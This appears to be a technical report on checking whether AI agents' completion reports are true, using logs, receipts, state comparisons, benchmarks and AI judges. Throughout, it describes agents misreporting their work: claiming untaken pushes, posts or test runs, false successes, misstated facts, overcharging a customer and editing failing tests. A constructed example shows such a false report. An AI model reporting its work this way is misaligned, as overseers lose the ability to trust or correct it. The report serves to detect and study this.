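A valid receipt shows that a call took place and what it returned, but not whether the returned answer was true. Maxwell notes that if a faulty or malicious server falsely returns "ok", the false result still gets a properly signed receipt. In Basu's tests, 1.3% of the claims that NabaOS marked as fully verified were wrong, mostly because the tool's output was mistaken.

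A receipt also doesn't show that the action had its intended effect or that the effect lasted. A receipt that preserves Microsoft's "202 Accepted" code is still genuine if the policy check then rejects the invoice, and a receipt for saving a file is still valid after the agent overwrites the file. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore recommends making the final check in the system that owns the state, which for a code change is the branch itself.

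## Splitting a report into claims and matching them to the log

Even with a trustworthy log, it is safer to check a report one claim at a time than to skim the log and judge whether the whole report seems fair. False claims often appear alongside real edits and passing tests, so a report can seem fair overall even when part of it is false.

### The procedure

1. Extract the claims. Each should be a single checkable statement, so "I fixed the parser and all the tests pass" contains two. Ticks and "PASS" labels in a table count as claims too.
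2. Rewrite each claim so that it names the action, its object, the version, the conditions and any quantity. "The tests pass" might become "all 48 tests passed on the final version of the code, on the agent's machine".
3. Name the record that would settle the claim.
4. Search for that record, and write down where and how.
5. Give one of the three verdicts: supported, contradicted or cannot be determined.
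6. Search in the other direction, from the log to the report, for actions that the report leaves out.

A vague rewrite in step 2 can lead a checker to accept a false claim. In one case from Yang and colleagues, a user wanted a card in the interface to show the reason for an error. The agent changed a list on the settings page instead, then reported that the reason would appear in the card. A checker would accept this claim if it looked for "an edit that displays the error reason", but not if it looked for "an edit to the card".

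The conditions a claim covers matter as much as the objects it covers. Another agent had to give newly created, rebuilt and recovered database tables the same indexes, which speed up searches. Two tests passed, and the agent reported "All tasks complete." But if a table already had a composite key (one made of several columns), the agent's code stopped before adding the indexes. Listing the kinds of table the claim covered would have shown that the two tests missed some of them.

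The evidence needs an equally exact description. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (2026) describes each piece of evidence by the version of the code, the check selected, the phase it reached, the operation it concerned and the recorded sign that something happened. It warns that neither a request for a check nor a running test program shows that the code in question ever ran.

Naming the record before searching for it makes a checker less likely to accept the first entry that looks relevant. Zhu and Chang give a precise standard for whether a record is good enough. Let $r$ and $s$ be any two possible runs, $K(r)$ the evidence kept from run $r$, and $T(r)$ the true answer to the claim in that run. The evidence is sufficient if runs with different answers always leave different evidence:

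$$T(r) \neq T(s) \implies K(r) \neq K(s).$$

The checker can ask whether the record could be the same if the claim were false. A "202 Accepted" code doesn't show that Dana has the invoice, because the same code would appear if the policy check had later blocked the email.

Recording how the search was done matters because the verdict can depend on it. Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, checked ten announcements of code fixes on a multi-agent platform that they run. In six cases, they found the safeguard in the file named in the announcement. In two more, the safeguard was in a different file, and they couldn't tell whether someone had edited the wrong file or named the wrong one. In the ninth, it was in a directory that they hadn't searched. In the tenth, they had recorded a failure, but the safeguard turned out to be within the search area, and they could no longer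 say what rule had produced the verdict. Ten claims are too few for a useful error rate, but two of the four apparent failures may have been mistakes in the checking.

Any readable report leaves out most actions, so in step 6 a checker can't treat every unreported action as a problem. The ones to check first are those that changed something, failed, or went beyond the request. *EPISTEME* (2026) describes a harness that makes some of these easier to find. The agent declares the type of call it is making, such as "readonly", and the harness compares the declaration with the call's effects. It flags a contradiction if, for example, a "readonly" call changed a file or a "cleanup" call deleted a file that the agent hadn't created.

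### A worked example

This example is constructed. A nightly export is missing some orders because of a date bug. The user asks a coding agent to fix it, add tests, push the work to the branch `export-fix` and tell the team. The agent reports:

> I updated the date parsing in `export.py` and added five tests. All 48 tests pass. I pushed the fix to `export-fix` and posted a note in the team channel. The next nightly export will include every order.

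The harness logged every tool call from the start of the run to the end:

| Entry | Time | Call | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02 | Read `export.py` | Contents returned |
| 2 | 10:04 | Edit `export.py` (date parsing) | Saved |
| 3 | 10:06 | Write `test_dates.py` | Saved, with four tests |
| 4 | 10:07 | Edit `settings.toml` (export timeout from 30 to 300 seconds) | Saved |
| 5 | 10:08 | Run the full test suite | Exit code 0, 48 passed |
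| 6 | 10:11 | Edit `export.py` (time zones) | Saved |
| 7 | 10:12 | Commit all changes | Exit code 0, commit `b7e41c9` |
| 8 | 10:13 | Push to `export-fix` | Exit code 1, rejected because the remote branch has newer commits |

The agent can reach the team's chat only through a tool called `post_message`, and the harness logs every use of it. The report contains six claims:

| Claim, rewritten | Record that would settle it | What the log contains | Verdict |
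|---|---|---|---|
| The agent changed the date parsing in `export.py` | An edit to the parsing that survives in the final version | Entry 2 made the change and entry 6 left it in place | Supported |
| The agent added five tests | Every edit to a test file | Entry 3 added four tests, and no other entry touches a test file | Contradicted |
| All 48 tests pass on the final version | A full test run after the last edit | The only run (entry 5) came before the edit in entry 6 | Cannot be determined |
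| The agent pushed the fix to `export-fix` | A successful push of commit `b7e41c9` | The push failed and the agent didn't try again | Contradicted |
| The agent posted a note in the team channel | A successful `post_message` call | No such call | Contradicted |
| The next nightly export will include every order | The export's output, compared with the orders | No export | Cannot be determined |

Nothing in the log contradicts the agent's claim that the tests pass on the final code, and the claim may well be true. But the agent had no basis for stating it as a fact, so it is still unfaithful. The checker can find out whether the tests pass by running the suite on commit `b7e41c9`. The claim about the nightly export can't be checked until an export runs.

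The verdict on the chat message holds only because the agent had no other way to post and the log has no gaps.

Checking the log against the report reveals entry 4, which records a longer timeout that the user didn't ask for and the report doesn't mention. The report also omits entry 1, but readers don't need to know that the agent read the file before editing it.

Yang and colleagues recommend that a correction keep the supported work and state what remains to be done. Here, that gives:

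> I updated the date parsing in `export.py` and added four tests. All 48 tests passed at 10:08, but I then changed the time-zone handling in `export.py` and have not rerun them. The push to `export-fix` failed because the remote branch has newer commits, so the work exists only in my local copy, as commit `b7e41c9`. I have not posted in the team channel. I raised the export timeout in `settings.toml` from 30 to 300 seconds, which you didn't ask for. I have not run an export, so I don't know whether the exported file now includes every order. The next step is to merge the newer commits, rerun the tests on the result and push again.

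The corrected report is longer, but it still gives the agent credit for the edit, the tests and the passing run.

### Automating the search for evidence

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* automates steps 3 to 5 with a system called Sauron. Sauron starts from a list of criteria for the job, such as "the saved Amazon total matches the retrieved account data", so someone using it to check an agent's report would first have to turn the report's claims into criteria.

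A language model then investigates. It can't see the whole log at once, but it can search it, open individual entries and read values from the final state of the system. Whenever it finds something relevant, it submits a small factual claim with a pointer to the source and one of twelve types. The types include:

- a named tool was called, optionally with a required success or failure status
- a named tool was never called
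- a call had particular arguments
- one event came before another
- a stored value matches the expected one
- the log and the final state disagree

Ordinary software checks the simplest types of claims. For example, it confirms that a tool was never called by searching all the recorded calls. If a claim needs interpretation, a separate model call receives only the claim and the cited passage, and decides whether the passage fully supports the claim. Sauron accepts the investigator's verdict only if verified claims support it. For the Amazon criterion, Sauron found $1,147 in the saved report and $1,832.48 in the account data, and marked the criterion "unmet".

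Sauron, using GPT-5.6 Sol, reached an F1 score of 0.96 at identifying unmet criteria, compared with 0.92 for the best of four rival systems. The test covered 100 personal-assistant jobs with 2,586 criteria that people had already graded. In a smaller test, removing Sauron's access to the log cut its score by 0.15.

In another test, which is closer to checking reports, the researchers planted faults in copies of 637 records and paired each with a clean version. Some faults removed a successful call or turned its result into an error, and others added a statement about an action the agent never took. Sauron caught 97% of the faults and wrongly flagged 2% of the clean versions. It did worst on faults that moved a call out of order.

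Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. On 117 records of agents doing general research tasks, Sauron located 73% of the errors that human annotators had marked, and got both the location and the type right for 44%. Many of the marked errors were in reasoning or planning, and these are harder to define than a missing call, so these figures don't measure how well Sauron would catch false reports. They are still a reason not to expect 97% in ordinary use.

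Sauron also marks undecided criteria as "unmet", but it labels them as missing evidence, so a checker who wants three verdicts can separate them from the failures.

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) leaves the verdict to a person and organizes the log to make the evidence easier to follow. The software groups log entries into units of work, such as a command with its output, and then into phases, such as inspecting data or validating a result. It connects them with labelled links, including "produces", "checked by" and "supports". A reviewer can start from the agent's final claim and follow the links back to the files and commands behind it.

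Kim and colleagues demonstrated this on two sessions but didn't measure its accuracy. In one session, an agent added a route-finding function to NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. After the first tests passed, the agent noticed that it should handle missing points in the network, so it added a safeguard and tested that separately. The agent mentioned one passing run in its final message, but the graph recorded the two runs separately and showed which behaviour each had tested.

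The main weakness is that a language model decides which entries belong together and which links to draw, so a "supports" link is itself a claim that needs checking. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these choices can be wrong and keep the original records available beside the graph.

### Missing and misplaced evidence

An automated checker must be able to abstain. Zhu and Chang's ClaimReceipt returns "pass", "invalid" or "inconclusive", and it doesn't accept a reported number if the records needed to recalculate it are missing. They built it to check claims about experiments, using 1,392 records from a simulated hotel market where software agents trade.

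Zhu and Chang defined twelve kinds of claim, such as how much a buyer gained from a deal. The transcript and final outcome together were not enough to settle any of them. A buyer's gain, for instance, depends on how much the buyer privately valued the room, which the transcript doesn't contain. The complete set of records settled all twelve. When Zhu and Chang withheld the private details, ClaimReceipt marked all six economic claims "inconclusive", although the public receipts still contained figures for them.

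ClaimReceipt also reproduced all five verdicts from an earlier manual audit, gave the expected answer on 11 planted faults and raised no false alarms on eight harmless variations. These are small tests that its creators designed, and Zhu and Chang point out that agreement with five verdicts doesn't establish accuracy. The written rules may also be unclear, because when the researchers gave them to a language model, its answers matched ClaimReceipt's on only three of the 11 faults.

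The approach requires someone to decide in advance which records each kind of claim depends on. That is practical for refunds or bookings, where the same claims recur thousands of times. It would be much harder for coding reports, which can contain almost any claim.

Evidence can also be genuine but attached to the wrong claim. Suppose someone attaches the receipt for a successful test run to the claim "I pushed the fix". Checking the receipt and the claim separately won't reveal the mismatch, because the test run happened and the agent did make the claim.

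Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, prevent such swaps by recording exactly where each claim appeared. Every receipt contains an anchor

$$\rho_c = (j, f, u, v, h_c),$$

where $j$ is the number of the event that contains the claim, $f$ is the text field within that event, $u$ and $v$ are the start and end positions of the claim, and $h_c$ is a hash of its wording. Another hash covers the anchor, the cited evidence, the log up to the agent's answer and the details of the run. If someone moves the receipt to a different claim or run, the hashes no longer match.

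In 1,280 trials, the researchers altered a claim or swapped its evidence, run or source version, and the system detected 1,275 of the changes (99.6%). The improvement over a conventional record with citations, a log and a shared run number was largest when they moved a receipt to another claim. Detection of these swaps rose from 22.7% with the conventional record to 99.2% with anchored receipts.

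An anchored receipt shows that nobody has changed the link between a claim and its source since the software recorded it. The receipt is valid even if the agent cited an irrelevant source. Hu and colleagues tested how much this matters on 384 pairs of claims and source passages that people had labelled. Treating every valid receipt as proof of support accepted 93.8% of the unsupported claims. Simple rules that looked for mismatched numbers, names, dates and contradictory words cut this to 7.3%, but also rejected about 15% of the supported claims. The experiments used claims about documents, so it is unclear how well the rules would work on reports of actions. The method also assumes that the software recording the run is trustworthy.

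### Common matching errors

A checker who matches only on a tool's name will accept the push in the constructed example because the log contains a push command, even though the exit code shows that the command failed. The problem is worse for agents that work mainly from a command line, since the same tool can run tests, delete files or do nothing important. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found a session in which the agent reported a push, but the log ended at `git status`, which only displays the state of the local files.

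They also found counts that no record supported, such as "modified 39 files" when the log showed only a handful of edits. A single command can change 39 files, so the small number of edits doesn't disprove the claim. The list of files in the resulting commit would show whether the count is right.

Another easy mistake is to accept evidence from an earlier version of the agent's work, because that evidence is real and often only minutes old. *AgentSWE* compared coding agents' final reports with the records and counted a report as unsupported only if the records contradicted it. In four of the six unsupported reports about newly built agents, the coding agent said that code worked or that it had verified the code, although the code had never run in its final form.

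Software can catch much of this. *Assay* (2026) stores hashes of the relevant code with each test result and marks the claim stale when any hash changes. In the constructed example, the edit at 10:11 would have made the test result stale. *PCM* (2026), a protocol for messages between agents, proposes a rule under which a claim of passing tests fails if the same suite failed later in the run. The agent would have to supply every record since the test, so it couldn't leave out the failure. That rule alone would miss the constructed example, where the agent changed the code and never retested. But the design also includes a rerun, in which the agent names a commit and separate software tests it in a fresh folder that the agent can't write to.

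Timestamp checks can also fail truthful claims. Lei and Lei required that a file's last modification come at or after the announcement of the fix, and three of their ten claims failed. But a truthful agent fixes the file before announcing the fix, so a checker should expect an earlier timestamp.

Treating an incomplete log as complete is riskiest when a search finds nothing. Sauron's rules limit a claim of absence to the records searched, and an empty search result doesn't count as proof. The rules also distinguish the absence of a tool call from the absence of a behaviour. LEDGER creates an explicit record when transcript rows are missing or unfamiliar, so a reviewer can see the gap.

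Checkers can also be too strict, as the automated detector was in the `npm install` case. Of Sauron's 65 disagreements with the human graders, 48 arose because it applied a criterion more strictly than they did. For example, one criterion required a report to give the next billing date as May 22, 2026. Sauron marked it "unmet" because the report said "May 22" without the year.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the depth of checking should depend on the decision being based on the claim. A checker can reasonably assume that a successful installation created its usual file. But if someone is about to rely on a claim that a security fix is running on a live service, it is worth checking the service itself.

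## Checking the state of the system directly

An agent's claim can be false even when the log contains a genuine success entry or the receipt is valid. The call may have had no effect, the agent may have undone the effect later, or it may have changed the wrong object, such as another customer's order. To find these errors, a checker has to look at the file, order or mailbox itself.

Failure messages can mislead too. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) describes an experiment on AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated personal apps, that separates what a tool reported from what happened. The researchers restarted agents partway through a task with a record stating that a change had succeeded or failed. They then loaded the database from either before or after that change, which gives four combinations:

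| | The change is in the database | The change is not in the database |
|---|---|---|
| The tool reported success | A report of success is true | A report of success is false, but the log supports it |
| The tool reported failure | A report of failure is false, and a retry may repeat the change | A report of failure is true |

Within each row, the agent starts with the same transcript, so only the database can show which report is true.

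### Comparing the state before and after

The basic method has four steps:

1. Before the agent starts, record the state of everything it could plausibly change.
2. Write post-conditions, which are tests of what must be true of the system if the claimed action took place.
3. After the agent stops, read the state again through a channel that the agent doesn't control.
4. Compare the two records, looking for requested changes that are missing and for changes that nobody requested.

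If $E$ is the set of changes the task calls for and $D$ is the set of differences between the two records, then $E \setminus D$ is the missing work and $D \setminus E$ is the unrequested change. Both should be empty. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, calls the second requirement the "frame condition", a term from program specification. It restricts what else may change, and it covers extra copies of a record the user did ask for.

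A record of the system's state before the agent acted shows whether an effect is new. In WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks in business software, Abrich deliberately skipped required fields in some forms. In nine runs the saved record was still correct because the skipped field's default value happened to be the requested one. If an agent had claimed to fill in that field, a check of the final record alone would have supported the false claim.

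A checker should log in to the service separately rather than rely on a screenshot or file from the agent, because the agent's own view may be incomplete or out of date. For instance, the email that Ash claimed to have deleted was gone only from the agent's own machine.

*LegacyWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate older desktop software, checks runs in a dental records program by comparing database snapshots from before and after. It accepts only the intended changes to rows or fields. When a run fails, it typically requires the monitored state to be unchanged, because a half-finished edit to a patient's record could be worse than no edit.

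A live system is harder to check than a benchmark because colleagues and automatic jobs change it while the agent works. An unexpected difference may have nothing to do with the agent. The log can show whether the agent made a call that could have caused the change.

### Post-conditions for five common claims

| Claim | Post-condition | Weak check that can pass wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| "I saved the file" | The file at the requested path has the intended contents, and no other file changed unexpectedly | A file with that name exists |
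| "The tests pass" | The full suite passes on the final commit, in a fresh environment | The suite passes in the agent's own folder |
| "I emailed Dana the invoice" | Dana's mailbox has exactly one new copy of the message, with the correct invoice attached | The Sent folder contains a message to Dana |
| "I refunded the order" | The payment provider lists exactly one new refund, for the right payment and amount | The order's status is "refunded" |
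| "I deployed the fix" | Every running server reports the new commit, and a request that used to fail now works | The service's health page returns "OK" |

A saved file with the right name may be empty or left over from an earlier run. In one simple task, LegacyWorld requires the file's contents to match the expected contents exactly. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark of agents that use computers and phones, also checks for files that shouldn't exist, and its photo tasks include similar files that the agent must leave alone. Nobody can specify every word of a long document in advance, so the checker can only test properties such as whether the file opens and has the required sections.

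A test suite that passes in the agent's folder can fail for everyone else, because the folder may contain a file or an installed package that the commit lacks. A rerun should start from a clean copy of the final commit and install everything again. It should include the original tests along with any new ones, since agents sometimes edit or delete tests that fail. It also helps to compare the number of tests that ran, because a suite that skips its failing tests can still finish with a success code.

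A copy of an email in Sent Items doesn't prove that it was delivered, so a checker who can't see the recipient's mailbox needs the receiving server's log. The checker also needs to open the attachment, since a file called "March invoice" may contain February's invoice.

A shop's order system and its payment provider may keep separate records, so marking an order as refunded doesn't necessarily move any money. Searching the provider's records for a refund of the right amount is a better check, but it could turn up a refund from last month. Comparing the provider's list of refunds from before and after the agent acted avoids this mistake and also reveals any duplicate refund. A claim that the customer has received the money needs evidence from the customer's bank.

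A passing health check doesn't confirm a **deployment**, because the old version of the service may be healthy too, as in the earlier "deployed and healthy" case. If several servers share the work, one test request may reach a server with the new version while others still run the old one.

### How tau2-bench and AppWorld compare states

Benchmarks have automated this kind of checking, and they differ in how much of the state they compare. The database check in tau2-bench comes from its predecessor, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025) introduced in *τ-bench*. Each task includes the database changes that a correct solution makes, and the customer's instructions allow only one correct outcome. When the conversation ends, the grader compares the final database with that outcome. The score is

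$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}},$$

where $r_{\text{action}}$ is 1 only if the databases are identical, and $r_{\text{output}}$ is 1 only if the agent's messages contain the required information. In one task, a customer returns a water bottle and wants to know how much money two options would save. The agent's messages must contain "54.04" and "41.64". The grader searches only for those strings, so a reply that swapped the two amounts would pass.

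*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) keeps the database comparison and adds other tests that a task can use. One compares the agent's actions with those in a reference solution, and another checks particular conditions in the final state. The telecom tasks use only these condition checks, such as whether the customer's phone has a connection. Different repairs can therefore pass, but the checks can miss an unrequested change that a full database comparison would catch.

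*ProST* (2025) summarizes how AppWorld checks the final database against several hand-written assertions for each task. In one task, the agent must send payment requests to coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. According to Abrich, the tests check which tables changed, confirm that no existing requests were edited or deleted, and use the recipient to match each new request to an expected share.

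To evaluate these checks, Abrich took correct solutions to 48 AppWorld tasks and planted errors in them. The checks rejected all 168 solutions with missing or wrong work, but were less reliable at catching unrequested changes. In the dinner task, Abrich sent one payment request twice, and the run still passed because the check matched requests by recipient, which merged the two copies. The same happened when he added a song to a queue twice. Across the variants of these two tasks, six runs with duplicates passed. Abrich then added one check per task type that counted the new records, and it rejected all six and accepted the correct versions.

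WorkArena checks for unrequested changes with a script in the web page that sets a flag when the agent changes a field outside the task. Submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the flag. When Abrich ran the check once after submission, it passed all 36 runs that had an extra field filled in. In a further test, a modified version that kept the flag outside the page rejected all 12 faulty runs and accepted all 12 correct ones.

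Abrich, whose company develops software for checking the effects of automated actions, chose the errors after reading the benchmarks' code, so the counts show where the checks can fail, not how often they do. Agents also repeat writes when no one has planted the error. Among AppWorld's published runs from 2024, 249 created a payment request. In 29 of those, the agent repeated the identical call, and six of the 29 left two identical requests in the database. All 29 runs failed their tests, nine of them at least partly because a test counted the new requests.

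*Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of 224 office-software tasks, grades the difference between the system's state before and after a run. Abrich describes its rule as closed-world, meaning that any change outside the expected set is an error. Deciding which changes to ignore is difficult because a correct run may still produce new timestamps and identifiers.

### ThinkingBox

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* opens with the example of a hotel guest who asks for a quiet room away from the lifts and ice machines. The agent finds the booking and says it has added the request, but the special-requests field is still empty, so the guest discovers the problem at check-in. ThinkingBox, which Microsoft released in 2026, runs agents in simulated business systems and inspects the records they leave behind. Its benchmark has 507 tasks set in a shop, a hotel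 company, a car insurer, a bank's internal IT desk and a consulting firm.

Every run gets a fresh copy of the records, so earlier runs can't affect the result. The agent can change records only through the tools for that task. When the agent stops, the evaluator collects the changes through functions that the agent never sees. For the quiet-room task, the booking must contain the preference and the support ticket must be marked as solved with the right resolution. The test compares a hash of the resulting database with a hash of the correct one. The agent can make the calls in any order, since it might sensibly open the ticket before the booking.

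Microsoft ran each task 20 times with each of 12 models, for a total of 121,680 runs. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, analysed the 79,853 that failed:

| What the failed runs had in common | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| The agent ended cleanly after making a state-changing call | 80.9% |
| The same, and the last tool response contained no explicit error | 67.2% |
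| A record had a wrong value | 77.6% |
| The run made an unrequested change | 43.3% |
| A required change was missing | 25.4% |

A checker who looked only for a state-changing call and a normal ending would have accepted four-fifths of the failures. That fraction isn't the rate of false reports. "Ended cleanly" means only that the final message contained an end marker and no question, so some of those messages may have admitted that the work was incomplete.

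Microsoft also assigned each failure to one main category. On average across the models, 77.5% fell under tool usage, such as an error the agent never recovered from, and 12.1% under a wrong change to the records. The 12.1% understates how often wrong changes occurred, because Li and colleagues assigned the categories in a fixed order, starting with tool errors. A run with both an unresolved error and a wrong change counted only as a tool-usage failure.

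A verified success is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed, so an operator who has checked one successful refund still has reason to check the next. GPT-5.4 completed 91% of the 507 tasks at least once in 20 tries, but completed only 128 of them every time. In Li and colleagues' later results, Claude Opus 5 completed 241 tasks every time and never completed 106.

### Delays, timeouts and effects that nobody can read back

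A check can wrongly reject a truthful report if it runs too early. In its shopping tasks, OS-Omni avoids this by reading the state repeatedly until it stops changing. But the state can also hold steady before an update is finished. If a Sent folder takes two minutes to show new messages, a checker that reads it every ten seconds will get the same result about a dozen times before a message appears.

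A timeout creates more uncertainty because the agent gets no answer to its request. The service may never have received the request, may have carried it out but had its reply lost, or may still be working on it. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) simulated these situations in six services, including billing, email and deployment, and checked the agents' actions against a complete record of their effects.

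Suppose the request times out at time $t_0$. If the service can take up to $\Delta$ longer to act, and new effects take $\lambda$ to become visible, an empty reading is conclusive only from

$$t_0 + \Delta + \lambda.$$

With a processing limit of 90 seconds and a Sent folder that lags by 120 seconds, the checker has to wait three and a half minutes before concluding from an empty folder that the message wasn't sent. Until then, the verdict is "cannot be determined". However, few services publish a processing limit, and without one an empty result is never conclusive.

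Li proves that an agent can't solve this problem by checking more carefully. To be sure of completing a lost request within some time $T$, the agent has to send it again by then. If the original request is delayed by more than $T + \lambda$ rather than lost, all readings before the second attempt are the same as if it had been lost, so the agent sends it again and the action happens twice.

In the experiments, when the service had acted but its reply was lost, the strongest models checked first and duplicated the action in only 0.5% of runs. When the request was still in progress, they duplicated it in 56% of runs. When the network delivered the request twice, the action was duplicated in 74% of runs. In that case the agent sees one call and one success, so its log doesn't show the duplicate. Across all the models, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs with a duplicated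 action.

An idempotency key, a label that the agent attaches to a request, prevents most of these duplicates because the service acts only once on each key. If the agent repeats the request with the same key, it gets the original result back. Offering keys for every action reduced duplicates from 28% of runs to 4%. But resending a request is a poor way to check a report, because it will carry out the action if the first attempt never happened.

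An agent can't always read back the effects of its actions. For example, one of the simulated social networks has no function for listing posts, so the agent can't confirm that a post appeared. A person with wider access may be able to check. Some effects appear on a screen but not in a file, and OS-Omni checks these from screenshots or the screen layout. If no such evidence exists, the checker can confirm only that the service accepted the request.

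### How a state check can mislead

An agent can read the right state and still draw the wrong conclusion. In one test, a browser agent running Llama 3.3 70B had to log in to a practice website. After it submitted the username and password, the page showed a "Logout" link, which the agent correctly took as a sign that it was logged in. It then clicked that link, which logged it out, and reported: "Login link is present, indicating a successful login."

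The agent had described the page accurately but concluded the opposite of what it showed. A separate program caught the error by checking for a "Logout" link, a success condition set before the run and hidden from the agent. Over eight sessions, the agent failed but reported success in 34 of 89 runs, with rates between 10% and 60% per session. The model is old and the test's provider has since withdrawn it, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents.

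A simple precaution is to run each post-condition on the starting state. "A Login link is present" was already true before the agent did anything, so it could not be evidence of a login. Barres and colleagues take this precaution in tau2-bench's telecom tasks, confirming that the problem remains unsolved until every step of the solution is complete.

An agent can also reach the correct end state but give a false account of how it got there, which a check of the end state alone would miss. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, reviewed runs by three models that had passed tau-bench's checks. Between 27% and 78% of these successes contained a procedural violation, depending on the model and type of task. GPT-5 identified the violations, and the researchers then read all 131 flagged successes from the airline tasks and confirmed 94–95% of them for each model.

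Several of the violations were false statements about the agent's work or findings. GPT-5 looked up a customer whose profile listed a regular membership, then described her as a Gold member when it handed the case to a human. The grader passed the run because the agent had correctly left the database unchanged. Kimi-K2-Thinking rebooked a customer on the correct flight but said it left at 5 p.m., when the record gave 11 p.m. Mistral-Large-3 got a customer's consent for a $69 upgrade and charged $209. Its next message mentioned the $209 but misstated the original price.

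The 27–78% range covers broken airline rules, misstatements of policy and unanswered questions as well as false reports. Mismatches between what the agent said and did made up 19% of the violations in GPT-5's flagged airline runs, 15% in Mistral's and 2% in Kimi's. Some of those mismatches weren't the agent's fault, because the simulated customer ended the conversation in the same message that approved an action. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) similarly found that 48 of 58 perfect-scoring tau2-bench runs by the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet contained at least one procedural violation.

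A state check can also reject legitimate work. In another airline task, GPT-5 correctly refused to cancel or change a ticket, then offered to book a new flight, which the rules allowed. The customer agreed, but the simulation ended before the agent booked it. The run passed, but Cao and colleagues note that it would have failed if the agent had completed the booking, because the expected database contained no changes.

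ThinkingBox has a similar gap in checking what agents tell users. Its tests check the final message in only 30 of the 507 tasks, so in the other 477 an agent can make the right changes, describe them wrongly and still pass. To catch such an error, a checker has to compare the agent's message with both the log and the final records.

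## Screening many reports with AI judges, simple classifiers and samples

A company whose agents write thousands of reports a day can't trace every claim to a log and a database. It can have software score each report and send the most suspicious ones for human review or a full check of the system's state. Scoring finds false reports, but the company has to check a random sample to learn how common they are.

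### Precision, recall and AUROC

Suppose a screening tool flags 50 reports and 30 of them are false. Its precision, the share of flags that are right, is 60%. If there are 40 false reports in all, its recall, the share of false reports it found, is 75%. Flagging more reports usually raises recall and lowers precision, so each number is hard to interpret without the other.

Many tools give each report a suspicion score and leave the user to choose the cut-off. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores rank the reports, whatever the cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen false report has a higher score than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

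Unlike AUROC, precision depends heavily on how common false reports are. Let $\pi$ be the share of reports that are false, $r$ the recall, and $a$ the share of true reports that the tool wrongly flags. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)a}.$$

A tool with $r = 0.8$ and $a = 0.05$ has a precision of 64% when one report in ten is false, but only 14% when one in a hundred is.

### Five AI judges and a word-frequency classifier

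Advani tested five AI judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) on 295 runs from tau2-bench, split roughly equally among false successes, true successes and admitted failures. Each judge read a transcript, judged whether the agent had completed the task, and gave its confidence. Advani tried five versions of the prompt, including one with a checklist, one that told the judge to go through the conversation turn by turn, and one that left out the agent's closing message.

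The best combination of judge and prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the closing message, separated false successes from true ones with an AUROC of 0.640. Showing Claude Sonnet 4.5 the benchmark's task specification, including the expected actions, gave 0.632.

A much simpler classifier did better. It weights each word and two-word phrase in a closing message by how often it occurs there and how rare it is in other messages, then learns from labelled runs which ones go with false success. On tasks outside its training data, it reached an AUROC of 0.83 or 0.85, depending on the learning method. A neural network with 184 million parameters did no better. The simpler classifier takes about a millisecond per run, while a call to an AI judge takes about four seconds.

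Much of what the classifier learns is specific to one kind of work. When Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, the AUROC fell to about 0.69. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain brought the simpler version's AUROC back up to 0.79–0.83. The same examples made the other version worse, so anyone who adapts a classifier to a new domain should retest it.

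The labelling method may have inflated the classifier's score. Advani's script identified false successes by their confident phrases but didn't require such phrases in true successes, so the classifier could have learned part of the labelling rule. When Advani removed the 30 most influential terms, the AUROC fell by only 0.001, which is reassuring. But the training and test data in that check shared tasks, so the classifier could still have benefited from recognising tasks that agents often fail.

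Advani also reports an AUROC of 0.95 for a classifier on AppWorld and at most 0.54 for judges. Every run in those tests had failed, so neither figure measures how well the method would distinguish false successes from true ones. The classifier only had to distinguish agents that declared success from agents that admitted failure, which is already clear from the status each agent wrote at the end. A judge that correctly marked every run as a failure would have scored about 0.5.

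### Did confident language mislead the judges?

Advani's explanation is that the judges treated a confident closing message as evidence of completion. The main support is a comparison of false successes with admitted failures on tau2-bench. Since both groups failed, a judge that went by the outcome would rank them about equally. Instead, the AUROCs were between 0.18 and 0.30, which means the judges consistently rated the false successes as more likely to be complete.

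Confident wording is probably only part of the reason. The same pattern appeared when the judges saw no closing message, and even when Advani removed everything the agent had said, leaving only the user's requests and the tool records. An agent that claims success may also have made more of the calls that a successful run would contain than one that gives up or hands the customer over. Without the closing message, four of the five judges were better at separating false successes from true ones, but their AUROC rose by less than 0.08, and DeepSeek-R1's fell.

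Errors in the benchmark could also have lowered the judges' scores. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined the 50 airline tasks in tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, and found problems in 25. In nine tasks the expected answer conflicted with the airline's policy, in eight the instructions were ambiguous, and in eight the database or the grading was wrong. When they excluded these tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent completed in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

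If similar errors remain in tau2-bench, some of Advani's "false successes" are correct work, and a judge is marked wrong for classifying them as correct. But these errors can't explain the whole result. If a share $e$ of the false-success labels were wrong, a perfect judge would still have an AUROC of about $1 - e/2$. With half of those labels wrong, that would be 0.75, well above the best judge's 0.64.

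### Checking single claims against the records

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector on GPT-6 Astra, a much newer model, and got far better results on a different task. FaithDetector reads an agent's complete report along with the preceding conversation and tool records. It compares each checkable claim with the records and returns a verdict with the evidence and its reasons. Its instructions draw on the team's taxonomy of admitted errors, so it looks for problems such as test results from the wrong version or overly broad claims of completion.

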